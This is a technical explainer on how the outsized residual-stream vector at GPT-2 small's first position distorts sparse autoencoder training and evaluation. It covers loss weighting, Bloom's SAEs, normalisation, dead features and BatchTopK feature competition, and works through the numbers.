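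In the released GPT-2 small, the coordinate reaches 3,000. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so the large coordinate has to outweigh both what the first token already contributed and whatever later layers add. With ordinary coordinates of 3.6, a value of 300 would work nearly as well as 3,000. If the ordinary coordinates grew to 16, roughly their typical size at the end of the network, LayerNorm would turn a value of 300 into only 15.5, compared with 25.3 for 1,000 and 27.4 for 3,000. A large margin is therefore useful in GPT-2's design, but the attention mechanism does little to explain why the value is 3,000 rather than 1,000.

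## What problems does it cause for sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors, using only a few features at a time from a dictionary of thousands. They hope each feature stands for one recognisable concept. LayerNorm rescales the large vector at position 0 before GPT-2's own layers use it, but many SAEs for GPT-2 take the residual stream before any LayerNorm, so they have to rebuild a vector that can be thirty times as long as its neighbours.

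### How one position can dominate the loss

A basic SAE turns a residual-stream vector x into a list of feature activations z, and then turns z into a rebuilt vector x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

As before, the W's are weights and the b's are biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual training loss, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, is

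loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared error measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the vector. The sparsity penalty ‖z‖₁ sums the activations, and λ sets how strongly the penalty favors having few nonzero ones.

Squaring gives long vectors much more weight. Suppose a context has 128 tokens, the vector at position 0 has a norm of 3,000, and the other 127 vectors each have a norm of 100. The squared norms are 9,000,000 for position 0 and 1,270,000 for the others combined, so position 0 accounts for 88% of the total. An SAE that reconstructs position 0 perfectly but leaves half the squared norm of the other vectors unexplained still explains 94% of the total.

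These norms are assumptions. The value of 3,000 matches the magnitude of coordinate 447 in GPT-2 small, but ordinary norms in that model grow with depth, and in GPT-2 Medium the ratio of position 0's norm to an ordinary norm is closer to ten than to thirty. The table shows how position 0's share of the loss depends on this ratio and on how the loss weights each error.

| Weighting of each squared error | Position 0's share, other norms 100 | Score of the half-failed SAE | Position 0's share, other norms 300 |
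|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 94% | 44% |
| Divided by the vector's norm | 19% | 60% | 7% |
| Divided by the squared norm (every vector scaled to length 1) | 0.8% | 50% | 0.8% |

Subtracting the average vector first, as a proper variance calculation does, only lowers position 0's share from 88% to 87%. Position 0 is one token in 128, so it moves the average by only about 23 in its own direction.

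The large norm at position 0 probably distorts the reconstruction score more than it distorts the learned dictionary. The vector at that position hardly varies, so a single feature can reconstruct most of it. Position 0 supplies most of the training signal until the autoencoder learns that feature, after which the remaining error is small.

Squared error at the first position also penalizes differences in magnitude that GPT-2 hardly uses. If an SAE returns 2,900 for a coordinate of 3,000, the error is as large as if it had returned zero for the whole vector at an ordinary position, yet the original and the reconstruction are almost identical after LayerNorm.

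### Bloom's SAEs

The best-known SAEs for GPT-2 small come from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). There are twelve, one for the residual stream at the start of each layer, and each SAE has about 25,000 features. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, in contexts of 128 tokens.

The weight position 0 had in training depends on how the loss was normalised, which two commenters on the post describe differently. One says the loss divides the squared error by the variance of the activations in the batch. This variance is the same for all tokens, so position 0 would keep its 88% share. The other quotes a line of code that divides by the norm of each centred vector, which would cut the share to about 19%. This commenter asked why the code took a square root, since dividing by the squared norm would have weighted all tokens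 equally. The 19% figure is the better guess because it is based on the quoted code.

Dividing by the norm also affects how much the sparsity penalty shortens rebuilt vectors. The penalty makes them slightly too short because it is lower for smaller activations. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about SAEs for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 small, argues that longer vectors should be shortened more. With the plain loss they aren't, at least when one feature of length 1 rebuilds a vector of length n. If z is the feature's activation, minimising (n − z)² + λz gives z = n − λ/2, so the shortfall is the same for every n.

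If the loss divides the error by n, the shortfall grows in proportion to n. With Bloom's λ of 0.00008 and an error averaged over 768 coordinates, the shortfall is about 3% of n. At position 0 that is 92, nearly the length of an ordinary vector in the example, though LayerNorm again makes it harmless.

Georg Lang, whom Bloom credits in the post, pointed out that squared error grows with the square of the norm while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it, so a fixed λ encourages sparsity less in layers with larger norms. By the same reasoning, the sparsity penalty in the plain loss would be thirty times weaker, relative to the error, at position 0 than elsewhere.

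Commenters also questioned the reported share of variance explained, which ran from 99% at the first layer to 91% at the eleventh. Bloom had not subtracted the mean when calculating the variance, which makes the score too high. Bloom agreed, recalculated the score for the layers in question, and got very similar results.

The order of averaging matters more for position 0. Dividing each token's error by that token's squared norm and then averaging gives the half-failed SAE in the example a score of 50%. Summing the errors and the squared norms separately before dividing gives it 94%.

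Bloom's numbers fit the token-by-token version better. The score was 98.1% just before the layer whose MLP makes coordinate 447 jump, and 97.0% just after it. A pooled score should have risen if the SAE reconstructed the huge vector at position 0 well. But the SAE may have reconstructed it badly, or the calculation may have left it out.

Bloom's training data probably included position 0, though the evidence is indirect. Bloom's feature dashboards use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens and count 3,145,728 tokens, which is every position. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, which shows the features of the first of these SAEs, has a control for showing or hiding BOS tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) describes SAE training in general as including the BOS token's vector from every prompt.

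### A failed replication with a different cause

One commenter could not reproduce Bloom's results. Bloom had reported a prediction loss of 3.33 when the SAE's output replaced the real residual stream at layer 1, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model. The commenter measured 6.45 on text from the same dataset. At layer 7, Bloom had reported 3.45, and the commenter measured 4.38.

The discrepancy came from context length, not position 0. Logan Riggs found that the SAEs worked as reported within the first 128 tokens and performed much worse after that. Bloom had evaluated them on contexts of 128 tokens, while the commenter had used texts of any length. Restricting the test to 128 tokens reproduced Bloom's results.

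The likely reason is that GPT-2 uses learned positional embeddings, and the SAEs' training data did not include those for positions beyond 127. An SAE the commenter trained on Pythia-70m, which doesn't use learned positional embeddings, did not deteriorate in this way, but its training also differed in other ways.

### Rescaling the vectors

OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small avoid the problem of size. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each vector's coordinates from every coordinate, then scaled the vector to length 1, before passing it to the SAE and calculating the error. They trained on contexts of 64 tokens, so position 0 accounts for 1 in 64 training examples and, whatever its original norm, the same share (about 1.6%) of the total squared norm.

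This is almost what LayerNorm does, so at position 0 the SAE, like GPT-2's own layers, receives very little information about the first token's meaning. The SAE is therefore trained to represent the same information that the model's layers use.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) faced a version of this problem between layers in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. For each of several models, including GPT-2 small, they trained a single SAE on the vectors from every layer. Plain squared error would have given priority to the layers with the largest vectors, so they standardised the inputs and divided the error by the variance. They were concerned about norms growing with depth, but position 0 creates the same imbalance within a single layer.

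Some forms of normalisation leave the imbalance unchanged. The example configuration in *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens software library, estimates the average norm and multiplies every vector by the same factor. This makes it easier to reuse settings such as λ from one layer to another, but position 0 still contributes the same share of the squared error. Position 0 also raises the average, from 100 to about 123 in the worked example.

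### Leaving position 0 out

The simplest remedy is to drop position 0 from the training data. This removes at most one example per context and stops one repeated vector from dominating the loss. The drawback is that when someone later runs the SAE on a whole text, the input includes a position the SAE wasn't trained on.

The failed replication shows how badly an SAE for GPT-2 can perform at positions missing from its training. Position 0 could well be worse, because its vector is so long. A chance cosine similarity of 0.04 between a feature's direction and an unrelated vector is negligible at an ordinary position. At position 0, with a norm of 3,000, the same similarity gives a score of more than 100, as much as a perfectly matching feature gets from an ordinary token. Thousands of unrelated features could become active at once.

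A badly reconstructed vector at position 0 could disturb the model's processing of the entire text, because later tokens in GPT-2 small direct more than half their attention to that position in most layers. A sensible precaution is to keep the original vector at position 0 and use the SAE only for the other positions. Skipping position 0 loses little, because its vector is the same for every text and so contains no information about any particular one.

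Position 0 also needs to be excluded from evaluation. In the worked example, an SAE that reconstructed the other 127 vectors perfectly but returned zero at position 0 would explain only 12% of the total squared norm.

Dropping position 0 may not be enough, because Heimersheim found large standard deviations at end-of-text tokens. A filter based on norm would catch the activations at both position 0 and end-of-text tokens.

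### A token on its own represents itself badly

Position 0 also makes it hard to study how GPT-2 represents a single word. The obvious method, running the model on that one token alone, puts the token at position 0, where the large coordinates overwhelm everything specific to it.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in Bloom's SAEs mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training data, which contains some short sequences millions of times more often than others, so an SAE reduces its error most by memorising them. The vector at position 0 is the extreme case. If every one of Bloom's contexts began with the BOS token, the same vector appeared about 2.3 million times among the 300 million training tokens.

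Their remedy is a lookup table T with one vector for each token t in the vocabulary, which they add to the SAE's output:

x̂ = W_dec z + b + T(t).

The table supplies what is typical of the current token, so the features can represent its context instead. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Across GPT-2's layers, the new SAEs reached the final quality of standard SAEs 6 to 10 times faster.

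To get good starting values for the table, Dooms and Wilhelm run the model on the BOS token followed by token t. They record the residual stream at the second token, where its size is normal.

A follow-up test compared several ways to produce a stand-in for a token's vector in running text, using 50 texts of 1,024 tokens each. It measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors in GPT-2 and several other models. Feeding the model the token alone gave the worst match. Putting any other token in front of it, even a random one, gave a much better match. For Gemma models, the BOS token worked best in that position.

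The most telling result comes from the control condition, which used the BOS token followed by the same unrelated token ("Plugin" in GPT-2) to represent every token. This still worked better than feeding in the correct token alone, which means that in GPT-2 an unrelated word at position 1 resembles a word in running text more than that word itself does at position 0.

For example, using the made-up norms, if one coordinate of an ordinary vector of length 100 changes from 0 to 3,000, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is only 0.03, even though all their other coordinates are identical.

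The follow-up also trained tokenized SAEs on GPT-2 with six ways of filling the table. Every two-token method gave a lower reconstruction error than single tokens. When single tokens fill the table, nearly every entry starts as a copy of the same enormous vector, which training then has to remove.

### Dead features

Some SAE features never activate on any input, and these dead features waste space in the dictionary. Some kinds of huge coordinates can cause dead features, but the kind at GPT-2's position 0 probably doesn't.

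Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features died on GPT-2, while 72% died on the protein model AlphaFold3. They traced the difference to coordinates that are large at every token. If μ is the average vector and w is a feature's encoder direction, the feature's score before any biases is

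w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The term w · μ is the same for every input. When μ is large, a feature that points away from it starts with a score so negative that no input can make it active, and an inactive feature receives no gradient to correct its direction.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They derive that the share of features with permanently negative scores is about Φ(−4.26/γ) for an SAE with random initial directions, tested on 100,000 examples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1, which is above GPT-2's value, the share is about one feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and competition between features kills many more.

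They apply LayerNorm to each token's vector before calculating γ, which shrinks position 0 to the same size as the other tokens. Their low γ for GPT-2 is therefore not a direct test of the large norm's effect. But skipping this step would not make position 0 look like a cause of dead features. In the worked example, a coordinate that is 3,000 at one token in 128 and zero elsewhere has a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 264. The large value adds far more to σ than to μ, so it would tend to lower γ.

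Bloom's SAEs also suggest that the large vector doesn't cause large numbers of dead features. About 20% of features were dead in the SAEs for layers 0 to 2, before coordinate 447 jumps. The figure was 14% at layer 3, 2% at layer 4, and zero from layer 6 onwards, although the large vector was present throughout those layers. Many other things change with depth, so this doesn't show that the vector is harmless.

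Position 0 may still affect the starting point of training. Simon and colleagues recommend initializing the SAE's bias b at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and Bloom did the same. In the worked example, position 0 shifts the mean by 23 but the geometric median by less than 1. Bloom noticed that some trained SAEs had biases closer to the geometric median than to the mean. A few very long vectors would produce that pattern, but any lopsided distribution would too.

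### Competition for active features

A large norm causes a more direct problem in SAEs where tokens compete for active features. BatchTopK, a popular design, replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget, such as an average of 80 active features per token. It keeps the highest scores across the whole batch, so some tokens can have far more than 80. A feature's score is the product of the length of its encoder weight vector, the norm of the input and the cosine similarity between the two vectors, so inputs with large norms have an advantage whatever their direction.

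In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compared a standard BatchTopK SAE with one whose score depends mainly on direction, using the language model Qwen3-8B. Most features in the standard SAE had no counterpart in the other, and 86% of the activations of these unmatched features fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

The standard SAE also reconstructed those tokens at 9.5 times their actual norm. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the best single feature could identify a concept such as a text's language. Accuracy averaged 67% for the standard SAE and 81% for the direction-based one, though their overall reconstruction quality was equal.

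Qwen3-8B itself relied far more on the direction of a token's vector than on its norm. Swapping two tokens' directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms. Competition across the batch is only part of the cause, because the direction-based score still helped by 5 to 7 percentage points when each token had its own fixed number of features.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-2's position 0 would have a severe effect at the start of training. The worked example has 24,576 features in random directions and a budget of 80 per token, or 10,240 for the whole context. About 12,000 features, half the total, have a positive score at position 0, and most of these scores exceed the highest score at any other position. Position 0 would therefore use up almost all of the budget. Training should reduce this, since one well-chosen feature can reconstruct most of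 the vector, but until then the other 127 tokens would receive little useful training.

It is less clear that GPT-2 would show the lasting damage found in Qwen3-8B. The high-norm group in Qwen3-8B was a quarter of all tokens, whereas position 0 is less than 1% of a 128-token context. Naihin and Stambler also found that the direction-based score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm too, while Qwen3-8B uses a variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Bloom's SAEs don't share a budget of active features across tokens, so position 0 cannot take active features away from other tokens.
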